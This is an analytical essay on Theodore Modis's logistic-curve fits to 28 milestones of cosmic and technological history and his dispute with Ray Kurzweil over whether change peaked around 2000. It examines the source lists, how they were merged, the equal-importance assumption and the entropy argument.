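# Logistic fits to the milestones of cosmic and technological history, and the claim that change peaked around 2000

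## What the dispute was about

Two opposite forecasts about the pace of change rest on the same set of dates, which the physicist Theodore Modis compiled for *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). The dates mark 28 turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis concluded that the world had changed fastest around 1990 and that change would slow from then on. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as evidence that change keeps accelerating and will be fast enough within a few decades to transform human life permanently.

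Both men started from the observation that the milestones get closer together over time. On Modis's list, more than 11 billion years separate the Big Bang from the first life on Earth, about 14,000 years separate agriculture from writing, and 45 years separate the transistor from the internet. Modis numbered these milestones from 1 to 28, took a short interval after a milestone to mean that it had brought a lot of change, and fitted two curves to the results. On the curve he preferred, the next milestone of the same importance comes after 38 years, and the intervals then keep growing. On the other curve, the next three intervals are 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years, and all future milestones occur within 26 years.

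Modis was a professional forecaster with a doctorate in physics from Columbia University. He did research at Brookhaven National Laboratory and CERN. According to his publisher's biography, he then worked as a management science consultant at Digital Equipment Corporation and ten years later founded Growth Dynamics, a strategic forecasting company. He had some reason to trust curves that level off. In his book *Predictions* (1992), he fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and projected a ceiling of 2.3 percent of all deaths, at a time when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. Deaths followed his curve closely until about 1995, after which better drugs reduced them.

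The 2002 paper appeared in the academic journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, and Modis followed it in 2003 with an article in the magazine *The Futurist*. When Kurzweil's book came out, the journal asked five members of its editorial board, including Modis, to review it. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis accused Kurzweil of "para-science" and admitted that he had got fed up around page 150 and stopped reading. He also made a second estimate of the turning point in the review, assuming Kurzweil was right about where the world stood on the curve, and found that milestones would keep speeding up until about 2020. He thought this agreed well with his earlier result, given how crude the methods were, but the two dates are thirty years apart.

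Kurzweil's book brought Modis's dates to a large readership through charts in its first chapter, under the heading "Epoch Four: Technology". The first chart plots events by how many years ago they happened and how long the next shift took to arrive. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The points fall near a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as proof that change has accelerated continually from biology into technology. He says he selected the events on the opening charts himself. He then shows the same trend in fifteen lists from various sources, and again in the 28 milestones, which he credits to Modis. In his review, Modis maintained that all the data in the chapter's graphs came from his own two articles. Whether or not Modis is right about the opening charts, the chart of 28 milestones is not an independent check on the chart of fifteen lists, because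 he made the milestones by condensing those lists.

### Exponential, logistic and life-cycle curves

Exponential growth adds the same percentage at every step. At 10 percent a step, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then 133, and the formula has no upper limit.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, begins in the same way but has a ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the rule behind it in words: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field are one of his examples. A few rabbits have few young, and a crowded field has little grass left for more, so the population grows fastest in between. In symbols:

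f(x) = M / (1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness, and x₀ is the midpoint, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and climbs fastest. The rate of climb, plotted by itself, makes a symmetrical bell that Modis calls the life cycle of the process:

f′(x) = Ma / ((1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))) (1 + e^(a(x − x₀))))

Suppose the field can feed 100 rabbits, the steepness is 0.1 and the midpoint falls at step 50. Modis uses these numbers to illustrate the two curves, and they give the following values.

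| Step | Logistic curve | Matching exponential | Logistic growth per step (life-cycle curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 2.50 |
| 60 | 73.1 | 271.8 | 1.97 |
| 80 | 95.3 | 2,008.6 | 0.45 |

For the first twenty steps, an observer counting rabbits would have no way to tell whether the population was following an exponential or a logistic curve. Well before the midpoint, the term e^(−a(x − x₀)) in the logistic formula is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and dropping the 1 leaves a pure exponential, M·e^(a(x − x₀)). The exponential is 11 percent above the logistic curve when the logistic reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 100 percent above it at the midpoint. Modis suggests that most people would call the two distinguishable at a gap of 15 percent, which occurs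 when the logistic reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. That threshold applies to clean data, and the gap has to be much wider when dates are as uncertain as those of early cosmic history.

Modis fitted the life-cycle curve, the bell-shaped rate of logistic growth, to his milestones because his figures represent the change each milestone brought, not a running total. This makes a logistic slightly easier to tell from an exponential, since their growth rates diverge sooner than their totals. The exponential rate is 23 percent too high at a tenth of the ceiling and four times the logistic rate at the midpoint. Still, only the latest milestones can distinguish the two curves. Modis notes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that everything before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend and has minimal influence on the fitted bell. The slope of the curve therefore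 comes from thirteen billion years of history, but the evidence that it bends away from an exponential has to come from the last five or six centuries.

Early data are also a poor guide to the height of a logistic curve's ceiling, as Modis's own work on world population shows. A curve fitted to twentieth-century figures levels off at about 9 billion people. When he fitted one to figures since the time of Christ, it levelled off at 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times higher. He did not see this as a contradiction, because successive small S-curves can add up to a large one. But then knowing that growth is logistic is little help in predicting the next few decades unless someone can show which S-curve the data are on. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, a later paper that discusses Modis's analysis, says that his milestones can be interpreted either as the first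 half of a logistic curve or as a sequence that ends in a singularity.

Modis's fits use the milestone number as x, rather than the year, because no ordinary curve plotted against calendar time could fit billions of years with few milestones followed by many in quick succession. An exponential in milestone number means that each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, a little under half in his fit. Intervals that shrink in this way add up to a finite span, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Growth that is exponential per milestone therefore becomes infinite at a definite calendar date, which is characteristic of hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's stated rule is milder. It has the rate of fundamental technical change double every decade, so the rate is enormous by 2100 but never infinite. The "exponential" that Modis tests against events is steeper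 than this rule, though Kurzweil's own use of the milestone charts contributed to the confusion.

### What the word "singularity" meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. Modis recalls that scientists at the BBC programme *Horizon* wanted to reserve the word for such cases and found even his papers on the subject "too speculative". Using the word for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said in the 1950s that ever-accelerating technical progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity".

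Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed, and in which people merge with the machines they have built. He says growth rates will remain mathematically finite and will only look vertical to people without enhanced minds. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, as he stated it in his 2012 reply to Modis, the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially, with a new technology taking over whenever an old one reaches the top of its S-curve.

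Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, traced the coming upheaval more specifically to the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence". He made this argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), first presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In the abstract of the symposium version, he predicted that the technical means to create such entities would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after.

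A slowdown in milestones would count against some of these ideas much more than others. An exponential in milestone number leads to a mathematical singularity, so a slowdown would be strong evidence against one. It would also count against Kurzweil's general picture of accelerating change, although his law concerns how much computing a dollar buys, which could keep improving while major turning points became rarer. It would barely affect the case for Vinge's singularity, because a machine more intelligent than any person could arrive as one more milestone after the curve had begun to flatten. Modis allowed for something similar in his 2020 update of the original paper, suggesting that the next milestone, due around 2033, could be a cluster of advances in artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

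### What would settle it

Modis has pursued the argument for more than two decades. His 2012 chapter appeared in a book with replies from Vinge and Kurzweil. In the journal article *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he wrote that complexity had reached its maximum and that no new milestone had appeared since the internet. For the 2025 paper, Modis dropped everything before the domestication of fire, added artificial intelligence as the fourteenth and latest milestone, dated 2023, and found a maximum "around our times". *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) makes the weaker claim that societal complexity "may be at a historical peak".

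The estimated peak has thus moved about three decades later since 2002, advancing along with the present date. This does not necessarily refute the claim, because a single step in milestone number near the midpoint covers decades, so a shift of that size may be within the method's error. But the same shift would also be expected if there were no peak and each new fit placed one near the end of the data.

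Choosing between Modis's logistic curve and Kurzweil's exponential depends first on whether the milestone dates are sound. The last century affects the curve's shape most, and Modis added his own list of milestones because the other sources had neglected that period. The choice also depends on whether all 28 milestones are about equally important, because only then can the interval after each one measure the change it brought. Even if both conditions hold, it may not be clear which curve fits better. Modis reported in 2002 that the logistic did, but in his 2006 review he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". The most important test is therefore whether the forecasts held, and they differ sharply. The exponential predicted a new milestone by about 2009 and several more by 2021, while the logistic predicted none until the 2030s.

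## How thirteen timelines became twenty-eight milestones

Modis compiled his first set of 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve described it well, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased, so he started again with other people's lists. He searched the internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of" and found scores of chronologies, many connected with classroom assignments. He kept the ones that stood out as complete and credible. Together with lists from books and articles, these gave him twelve sources. He added his own list as the thirteenth, partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

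### The sources

The longest list is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Four more of the outside lists start with the Big Bang: a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, a *Scientific American* article by the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk, the book *Cosmic Odyssey* by the astronomer Jean Heidmann, and a list that the biochemist Paul Boyer gave to Modis.

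Another four cover the history of life. They come from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a University of Arizona website, a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and the biochemist David Nelson at the University of Memphis. The remaining three deal with human ancestry. The palaeoanthropologist Phillip Tobias wrote one for the UCLA symposium volume. Modis drew the other two from *The First Humans*, edited by Göran Burenhult, and *From Lucy to Language* by Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar.

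| List | Dated entries | Earliest entry (years ago) | Last entry before the present (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan | 47 | 15 billion | 500 |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | 13 billion | 508 |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 16 | 3.5 billion | 100,000 |
| University of Arizona | 17 | 4 billion | 2 million |
| Boyer | 23 | 15 billion | 100 |
| Barrow and Silk | 23 | 20 billion | 100,000 |
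| Heidmann | 12 | 15 billion | 400 |
| UCLA symposium | 18 | 4.6 billion | 2 million |
| Tobias | 23 | 16 million | 5,000 |
| Nelson | 22 | 4.5 billion | 59,000 |
| Burenhult | 23 | 60 million | 35,000 |
| Johanson and Edgar | 14 | 4.4 million | 100,000 |
| Modis | 25 | 15 billion | 5 |

These entries add up to 283. Modis gives the total as 302, and Kurzweil, describing the same material, gives it as 203. Three of the 283 stand for the present and have a date of zero, which cannot be plotted on a logarithmic scale. One of these is Sagan's only entry for the twentieth century. Seven of the twelve outside lists have nothing between 35,000 years ago and the present, and only Sagan's, the museum's, Boyer's and Heidmann's have anything from the last 4,000 years.

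The compilers also had different purposes. According to Modis, only he and Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Others, such as Sagan and the museum, wanted to put events into perspective, but Modis argued that they too had judged which events were most significant when they chose what to include. This is reasonable for Sagan, but much less so for Johanson and Edgar's list, which contains only species of early humans and their relatives, or for Burenhult's, in which one entry is a fossil jaw, the Samburu maxilla. A catalogue of fossils depends on what palaeontologists have found, and its compiler need not regard any entry as a turning point.

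Modis noticed a different problem with Sagan's list. If 15 billion years fill one calendar year, each second of that year stands for about 475 years. Sagan's last entries before the present are 2,900, 2,400, 1,900, 1,400, 1,000 and 500 years old, so he seems to have picked an event for each of the final seconds of his calendar. The spacing of those entries comes from the calendar, so it doesn't show how fast history was moving.

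### Merging by date

To combine the lists, Modis put all the dates into one histogram, which divides time into buckets and counts the entries in each. He made the buckets wider going back in time, because if they were all long enough to be useful for the age of the dinosaurs, the whole of human history would fit into one. After trying various sizes on ordinary time scales, he chose the widths so that each bucket caught one cluster of entries. Each cluster became a canonical milestone, with its peak as the date and the spread of its entries as the error. If a cluster had only one entry, he assigned it the average error.

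Some of the milestone dates can be checked by averaging entries in the published lists. Six lists date the Big Bang to between 13 and 20 billion years ago, and their average is 15.5 billion, the date of milestone 1. Thirteen entries lie between 38 and 66 million years ago, and they average 54.6 million, the date of milestone 9. Modis labels this milestone with the asteroid collision that killed the dinosaurs. Four lists date the collision or the extinction to 65 or 66 million years ago, but five of the thirteen entries are fossil primates from Burenhult's book, which make the average more recent. Modis acknowledges that the asteroid appears too recent for this reason, and Kurzweil points out the same error in an endnote.

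The clustering therefore grouped entries by date, regardless of subject. Kurzweil describes the merging as "combining identical, similar, and/or related events", which makes it sound more discriminating than it was. For example, Sagan's list dates agriculture to 19,000 years ago, while Modis's own list dates it to 10,000. In the canonical set, the invention of agriculture is milestone 19, at 19,200 years. Modis's entry seems to have gone into milestone 20, "techniques for starting fire/first cities", whose date of 11,000 years is exactly halfway between his 10,000 and Sagan's 12,000 for the first cities. Unrelated events could also be grouped together. Heidmann's list puts the invention of writing 40,000 years ago, roughly 35,000 years too early, so the entry falls among the cave paintings of milestone 18.

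The buckets matter because they can create the pattern that the fits are supposed to test. If someone divides the past at 100, 200, 400 and 800 years ago, and so on back to the Big Bang, and takes one event from the middle of each bucket, each milestone will be twice as old as the next and each interval half as long as the one before, whatever the events are. The result is exponential growth as a function of milestone number. Modis's 28 dates run from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each interval would be 45 percent of the one before. In the exponential he fitted, the figure is 47 percent. So the overall straight line on a logarithmic chart is close to what widening buckets would produce from any history with an event in every bucket.

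Modis's buckets were not perfectly even, and neither are the resulting dates. Most milestones are between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next one, but milestone 27 is ten times as old as milestone 28. Such irregularities could still provide evidence about the shape of the curve, but they also depend on where Modis put the boundaries, which he chose after looking at the data.

Modis's choice of buckets determined how many milestones each period received. The lists contain 37 entries from 300 to 620 million years ago, including the first fish, land plants, insects and reptiles, which the canonical set combines into one milestone. Excluding the three entries for the present, the lists contain six entries from the last 300 years, and the canonical set has four milestones. Splitting the older milestone or merging the recent ones would change both the intervals and the milestone numbers, which are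 the horizontal axis of the fitted curves. Any histogram requires a choice of buckets, and Modis was open about how he made his. But he published fits for only one arrangement, so readers cannot tell how much the result depends on it.

### Where the latest milestones come from

The following table shows twelve of the 28 canonical milestones with Modis's dates, counted back from the year 2000. The last column shows which of his lists have an entry close to each date.

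| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Lists with an entry near that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Big Bang | 15.5 billion | six lists |
| 6 | Cambrian explosion, plants on land, first insects and reptiles | 430 million | ten lists |
| 9 | Asteroid collision, first primates | 55 million | eight lists |
| 19 | Invention of agriculture | 19,200 | Sagan |
| 21 | Wheel, writing, archaic empires | 4,907 | Sagan, museum, Boyer, Tobias, Modis |
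| 22 | Democracy, city states, Buddha | 2,437 | Sagan, Modis |
| 23 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 1,440 | Sagan |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 539 | Sagan, museum, Boyer, Heidmann, Modis |
| 25 | Industrial revolution, French and American revolutions | 223 | Boyer, Modis |
| 26 | Modern physics, radio, electricity, car, aeroplane | 100 | Boyer, Modis |
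| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Modis |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | Modis |

Milestones 27 and 28 appear in no list except Modis's own. Milestones 25 and 26 have some support from Boyer, but Boyer supplied no dates, so Modis assigned them himself. Boyer's wording is also much vaguer than the canonical labels. The entry that Modis placed 200 years ago describes a population explosion caused by people's control over nature, and the one he placed 100 years ago describes a "remarkable understanding of nature". Neither mentions a steam engine or a radio. Modis therefore chose the dates of all of the last four milestones, which determine the three intervals between them. The objection that made him abandon his first 20 milestones still applies to the last few centuries, the only period that can distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential.

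The dates of the milestones just before these are not much better supported. Only Sagan has entries between 675 and 1,900 years ago, so the date of milestone 23 reflects the third-to-last second of his calendar. Milestone 24 is dated to 539 years ago, but the five lists with entries for the Renaissance or the beginnings of modern science place them 400 to 508 years ago. Modis's list also has gunpowder, at 675 years, and including it in the cluster would explain the earlier date. Milestone 25 is harder to reconstruct, because the only two entries near it are 200 and 225 years old, and their average is 212.5, not 223. This mismatch and the 19 entries missing from his total suggest that the published lists are not exactly the data he used.

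In Modis's defence, nobody seriously disputes when the transistor or the internet appeared. He has since replaced the old set with 14 milestones selected from a collection of 128, and the recent dates have barely moved. In the version he published in 2026, the industrial revolution is 200 years before 2000 instead of 223, modern physics 97 instead of 100, and nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor 51 instead of 50. The Renaissance moves from 539 to 487. Older dates shift much more, with the domestication of fire moving from 325,000 to 700,000 years before 2000, and agriculture, which now shares a milestone with the first cities, from 19,200 to 10,070. Modis says that Nobel laureates and other reputable sources have corroborated his choices, and he describes the milestones as a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure.

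Stable dates do not settle which events belong on the list, and that choice affects how much acceleration the list shows. In 2002, a reviewer brought Richard Coren's book *The Evolutionary Trajectory* to Modis's attention. Coren names 13 critical transitions, the last two being printing and digital computing, with dates that correspond to 1445 and 1945. The second date is good outside support for a milestone in the middle of the twentieth century. But Coren has a single interval of 500 years between printing and computing, while Modis divides nearly the same period into intervals of 316, 123 and 50 years, because he counts the industrial revolution and modern physics as milestones in between. Coren's single interval cannot show any acceleration within those five centuries.

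### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil anticipates the suspicion that he chose convenient events. He argues that the straight line on his chart "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because lists from many different sources show the same acceleration. He plots fifteen of these lists together. The points form a thick band, which he attributes to noise, since authors date the same event differently and choose events by different criteria.

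The fifteen lists are Modis's thirteen, Coren's, and one labelled "Modis 2003". Modis objected that the last was just the average of thirteen of the others, and accused Kurzweil of boasting of "15 independent sources". Kurzweil calls them "fifteen different lists" in his main text, but in an endnote he describes Modis's material as thirteen independent lists, counting Coren's and leaving out Modis's own. He adds there that Modis supplied the exact dates for Sagan, the museum and Boyer.

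Modis is right that plotting the average beside the lists adds no evidence, since it is bound to follow the same trend as the lists that went into it. But his objection also applies to his own work. In 2002, he wrote that the other twelve lists had influenced his "to some extent", and by 2006 he was calling both his list and Boyer's "heavily biased" by the rest. Boyer dates the first humans to 2.6 million years ago and the widespread use of stone tools to 1.7 million years ago, exactly as Sagan does, so their agreement confirms nothing. Modis also conceded that some of the data were weak from the start, such as an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

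In his 2012 chapter, Modis put the number of independent timelines at twelve out of fifteen, although a page earlier he had called his data "thirteen independent timelines". He added that only Sagan's gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Most of the others covered limited periods, and each specialist concentrated on their own discipline, which gave the milestones uneven weights. Even twelve is generous, because two of the lists come from the same symposium volume.

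Kurzweil's argument is still fairly strong for the distant past. Physicists, biologists and palaeoanthropologists compiled most of these lists without any interest in a singularity, and their entries get closer together from billions of years ago to tens of thousands. That is hard to attribute to one person's selection, although it could reflect a tendency that all the compilers share, such as remembering recent events better. The argument fails for the recent past because, without the lists by Modis and Boyer and the average that includes them, the only entries since 1400 are a handful around the Renaissance and Coren's entry for computing. Those are too few to show whether change was still speeding up in 2000.

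## How dates were turned into a measure of change

After settling the 28 dates, Modis had to work out how much each milestone had changed the world, but there was no accepted unit of complexity. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had asked whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac and found that none of the mathematical definitions he knew was much help. Modis therefore based his measure on the number of years from each milestone to the next, which he knew for nearly all of them.

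He began with punctuated equilibrium, a theory that the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. It holds that life changes little for long periods and then a great deal in short bursts. If complexity in general grows like this, a graph of its history looks like a staircase, with a step up at each milestone and a flat stretch until the next. Modis reasoned that a milestone is more important if the step is higher, and also if the world then stays as it is for longer:

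importance = complexity change × interval

The second part of this is open to doubt, though he considered both parts intuitively obvious. The transistor helped make the internet possible, yet under the formula, the sooner the internet followed, the less important the transistor was, for a step of a given height.

Nobody can observe either importance or complexity change directly, so the formula gives no numbers until someone fixes one of the two. Modis fixed importance by assuming that all the milestones matter equally:

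complexity change = constant / interval

Modis drew this as a row of rectangles with equal areas. The width of each rectangle is the interval and its height is the complexity change, so a milestone with half the interval has twice the complexity change. The area is a constant that only sets the units. Modis's printed forecasts pair an interval of 38 years with a complexity change of 0.0265, which gives a constant of about 1. With a constant of 1, the complexity change is 1/123 for the industrial revolution, 1/50 for modern physics, and 1/45 for the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy.

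| No. | Milestone | Years to the next milestone | Complexity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Invention of agriculture | 8,200 | 0.0001 |
| 21 | Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 0.0004 |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 316 | 0.0032 |
| 25 | Industrial revolution | 123 | 0.0081 |
| 26 | Modern physics, radio, car | 50 | 0.0200 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 0.0222 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | not yet known in 2002 | none |

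The internet was the latest of Modis's 28 milestones. The formula needs the date of the next milestone, so the internet had no value and Modis had only 27 values. Until a new milestone arrives, each passing year lowers the highest value the internet could get. With no new milestone by the end of 2026, 31 years after Modis's date for the internet, that limit would be about 0.032. But Modis has since added artificial intelligence, dated 2023, which sets the internet's value at 1/28, or 0.036. The complexity attributed to the internet therefore depends on the decision whether to count artificial intelligence as a milestone.

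Modis later forecast that artificial intelligence would have a greater impact than the internet, and he expected the following milestone around 2050. In the formula, this means an interval of about 27 years instead of 28.

### Milestone number as the horizontal axis

Modis plotted complexity change against milestone number, so the 8,200 years after the invention of agriculture are as wide on his chart as the 45 years after the transistor. He gave entries from the individual lists fractional numbers according to their dates, which let him plot all thirteen lists on the same axis. Because milestone number increases by one however short the interval, the curve doesn't turn vertical as the intervals approach zero. Modis later called milestone number "a logistic time scale".

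A curve on this axis shows how each interval compares with the one before, and its horizontal position is a milestone number, not a date. To date a future milestone, Modis divided the constant by the curve's height to get an interval, then added that interval to the date of the previous milestone. His fit placed the peak at milestone number 27.89, which is 89 percent of the way from the transistor to the internet. Counting off 89 percent of the 45 years between them gives 1990. No data point lies between those two milestones, so the data give no reason to prefer 1990 to the years around it.

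Modis used the symmetry of the bell curve to estimate when the universe will end. If the intervals after the peak mirror those before it, the future should last about as long as the past, which gave him roughly 15 billion years. He thought this did not really conflict with the view that the solar system would end in about 5 billion years. But his figure depends on where the list begins. By the same reasoning, a list starting with the first life on Earth would give about 4 billion years, and his 2026 list, which starts with the domestication of fire, would give 700,000. The milestones can at most indicate how often similar milestones will occur, not how long the universe will last.

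### Are the milestones equally important?

Once importance is constant, the measure depends only on the spacing between milestones. One divided by an interval is a frequency, so a complexity change of 0.02 means two milestones per century, and 0.0222 means 2.2 per century. "Complexity change peaked around 1990" therefore means that the listed milestones were closest together around then. An independent measure of complexity would have to use something researchers could observe without knowing the dates, such as the energy a system uses per gram. Kurzweil proposes a definition of this kind, the minimum amount of meaningful, unpredictable information needed to describe a system, but neither he nor Modis calculates it for the 28 milestones.

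The same dates would give a very different history if every milestone were assumed to have added the same amount of complexity, instead of being equally important. The formula would then make importance proportional to the interval. The invention of agriculture would be about 180 times as important as the transistor, and the chart would show importance falling steeply towards the present. The dates don't favour either assumption, so equal importance needs a separate argument.

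Modis argued that he had used only the most important milestones, and he justified leaving out the rest with Pareto's rule, under which 20 percent of the milestones account for 80 percent of the complexity. He then argued that because the milestones he kept are all highly important, the differences between them are small compared with their average importance. That reasoning works for height, since the ten tallest people in a country are nearly the same height, but it can fail for wealth, because the ten richest may have very different fortunes. Pareto's rule describes quantities like wealth, and in the distribution behind it, the same 80/20 split recurs within the top group. If the complexity of the 28 milestones followed that pattern, the average milestone in the top fifth would have added 16 times as much complexity as the average milestone among the others.

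A remark in Modis's paper also counts against treating the milestones as equally important. He says that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of theirs. Yet the number of events in each canonical milestone varies widely. Milestone 6 combines several major steps in the history of life, while milestone 19 has only agriculture. In Modis's list, the entry for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy also includes the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Adding up the importance of the events would give these milestones different weights, but the formula weights them all equally.

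The following table shows how much this matters for the last three values, if one milestone is twice as important as its neighbours.

| Assumption | Industrial revolution | Modern physics | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally important | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Industrial revolution counts double | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Modern physics counts double | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
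| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy count double | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.044 |

If modern physics counts double, complexity change peaks with that milestone and then falls by almost half. Modern physics would need to be only a little over 11 percent more important than the next milestone, which combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, to have the higher value of the two. If that next milestone counts double instead, complexity change rises by more than 100 percent at the last step, roughly what an exponential requires. Modis observes that his two fitted curves describe the data about equally well except at this last point, which the exponential overestimates. The exponential gives a value of about 0.035, which the milestone would reach if it were 1.6 times as important as the average. That is plausible for a cluster of three major discoveries.

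The equal-importance assumption matters much less over longer periods. Between agriculture and the transistor, complexity change rises by a factor of about 180, so doubling or halving a few values would still leave a steep rise. The general finding that milestones on these lists get closer together can therefore hold even if the assumption is quite wrong, but distinguishing a peak from continued acceleration requires it to be roughly right.

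The formula also counts extra detail as extra complexity, which is a problem if compilers lower their standards as they approach the present. Suppose one historian divides a thousand years into two equal intervals and another divides them into ten. The first list gives a total complexity change of 2/500, or 0.004, and the second gives 10/100, or 0.1. The second list has five times as many intervals but 25 times the total, for the same history. Modis recognised that longer lists must contain less important milestones, and rescaled the lists so that they gave equal totals over the same period. This corrects for differences between lists, but not for a single list that includes lesser events in recent centuries than in the distant past.

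Modis listed the assumption of equal importance among the errors that his chi-square values could not reflect, and Kurzweil repeats this warning in an endnote. In 2026, Modis defended the assumption again, for 14 milestones that all concern human beings. He argued that each had changed later human development enough to make them "broadly comparable in civilizational weight even if not identical in scale". This is easier to accept than equating the transistor with the formation of the solar system, but rough equality is not enough when an 11 percent difference can reverse the order of two values. Small changes to the dates on the 2026 list also remove the difference between modern physics and the nuclear energy cluster, which now both have intervals of 46 years.

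### Mass extinctions

Modis reports that Kurzweil questioned the link between intervals and complexity because complexity sometimes fell between milestones, for example in mass extinctions, even though the milestones kept getting closer together. Modis agreed that the world may seem less complex immediately after an extinction. He replied that the upheaval gives rise to new mutations and species, so the world is more complex by the next milestone than it was before the extinction.

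His answer may be right about biology, but his data cannot confirm it. The formula divides a positive constant by a number of years, so the result is always positive and would show an increase in complexity at every milestone even if the world had become simpler. It counts even the asteroid collision of milestone 9 as an increase.

In chapter 2 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil attributes to Modis the view that the epochal events of evolution are increases in complexity, and calls it "not precisely correct". Kurzweil argues that evolution increases order, by which he means how well information fits a purpose. A change in the pivot point of the thumb gave human ancestors a precise grip without making them much more complex, and a scientific theory can improve by becoming simpler. He also says that asteroid impacts temporarily increased chaos but ended up deepening the order that evolution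 had created, which is close to Modis's reply.

Because Kurzweil distinguishes order from complexity, he could accept a decline in complexity without giving up his claim that evolution accelerates. But the distinction does not make the milestones easier to measure, because he says order is harder to measure than complexity and needs a separate standard of success for each situation.

### Complexity as the rate of change of entropy

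Twenty years after the original paper, Modis offered a theoretical reason to expect a peak. The argument starts from entropy, roughly the number of ways a system's parts can be arranged, which tends to rise in a closed system until it reaches a maximum. Modis defined entropy as information content and complexity as the capacity to incorporate information at a given time. Cream sitting on top of coffee and a uniform mixture of the two are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are not. Complexity is therefore highest partway through the mixing, when entropy is rising fastest. Modis expressed complexity as the rate of change of entropy, C = dS/dt, so if entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell curve.

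Modis's 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a six-sided die that people throw for centuries. As its corners wear down, the die can also land on a rounded corner, and this seventh outcome makes the result harder to predict. Eventually the die wears into a perfect sphere, which lands the same way every time. He describes the sphere as having maximum entropy and minimal complexity.

The example depends heavily on Modis's definitions. By the usual measure from information theory, one throw of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A seventh outcome could raise this to at most 2.81 bits, and a sphere with only one outcome has an entropy of zero. The entropy of a throw therefore rises and falls as Modis's complexity does. He uses "entropy" to mean the running total, which reaches its maximum at the end. Modis concedes that the relationship comes from his definitions and "cannot be rigorously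 generalized in all cases".

Other definitions of complexity partly support Modis's idea. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* defines it as the information in a system multiplied by the system's distance from a state in which all possibilities are equally likely. This is zero for both perfect order and complete disorder, as Modis would expect. But when systems have more than two possible states, those with the same entropy can differ in complexity, and complexity peaks at lower entropy as the number of states grows. So complexity can rise and fall without peaking at the midpoint.

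Applying the theory to the milestones also changed what the numbers meant. In 2002, the values were increases in complexity, and the conclusion was that complexity would keep growing, but more slowly. In 2022, without any new data, Modis treated the same values as complexity itself and their running total as something like entropy, and concluded that complexity would decline.

The equation also conflicts with the milestone formula if t means calendar time. Adding up complexity over time means multiplying each value by its interval, and the formula makes that product the same for every milestone. Entropy would then rise by an equal amount at each milestone, giving a straight line on Modis's chart. He gets an S-curve because he adds the values without multiplying them by their intervals, in effect using milestone number as time. That choice is consistent, but entropy in physics rises in real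 time, so there is no physical reason to expect a bell curve in milestone number.

Human society is also not a closed system, because the Earth receives energy from the sun and radiates heat into space. Kurzweil made this point about evolution in 2005. Modis accepts that the milestones describe an open system, and in his 2026 paper he does not settle whether the acceleration will continue, level off or decline. The theory does not place the peak near the present even for the universe as a whole. Modis puts the end state after the last black holes have evaporated, and a black hole with the mass of the sun would take more than 10^60 years to evaporate.

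## The logistic and exponential fits

Modis fitted two formulas to his 27 values of complexity change, with X standing for the milestone number. The exponential formula is

complexity change = e^(aX + b)

The other formula was that of the life-cycle curve, which has a ceiling M, a steepness a and a midpoint X₀.

He worked with logarithms, because the last value is more than a hundred million times the first and would otherwise have swamped it. He got these results:

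| | Exponential | Logistic life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness a | 0.7554 | 0.7735 |
| Constant b | −23.749 | none |
| Ceiling M | none | 0.1375 |
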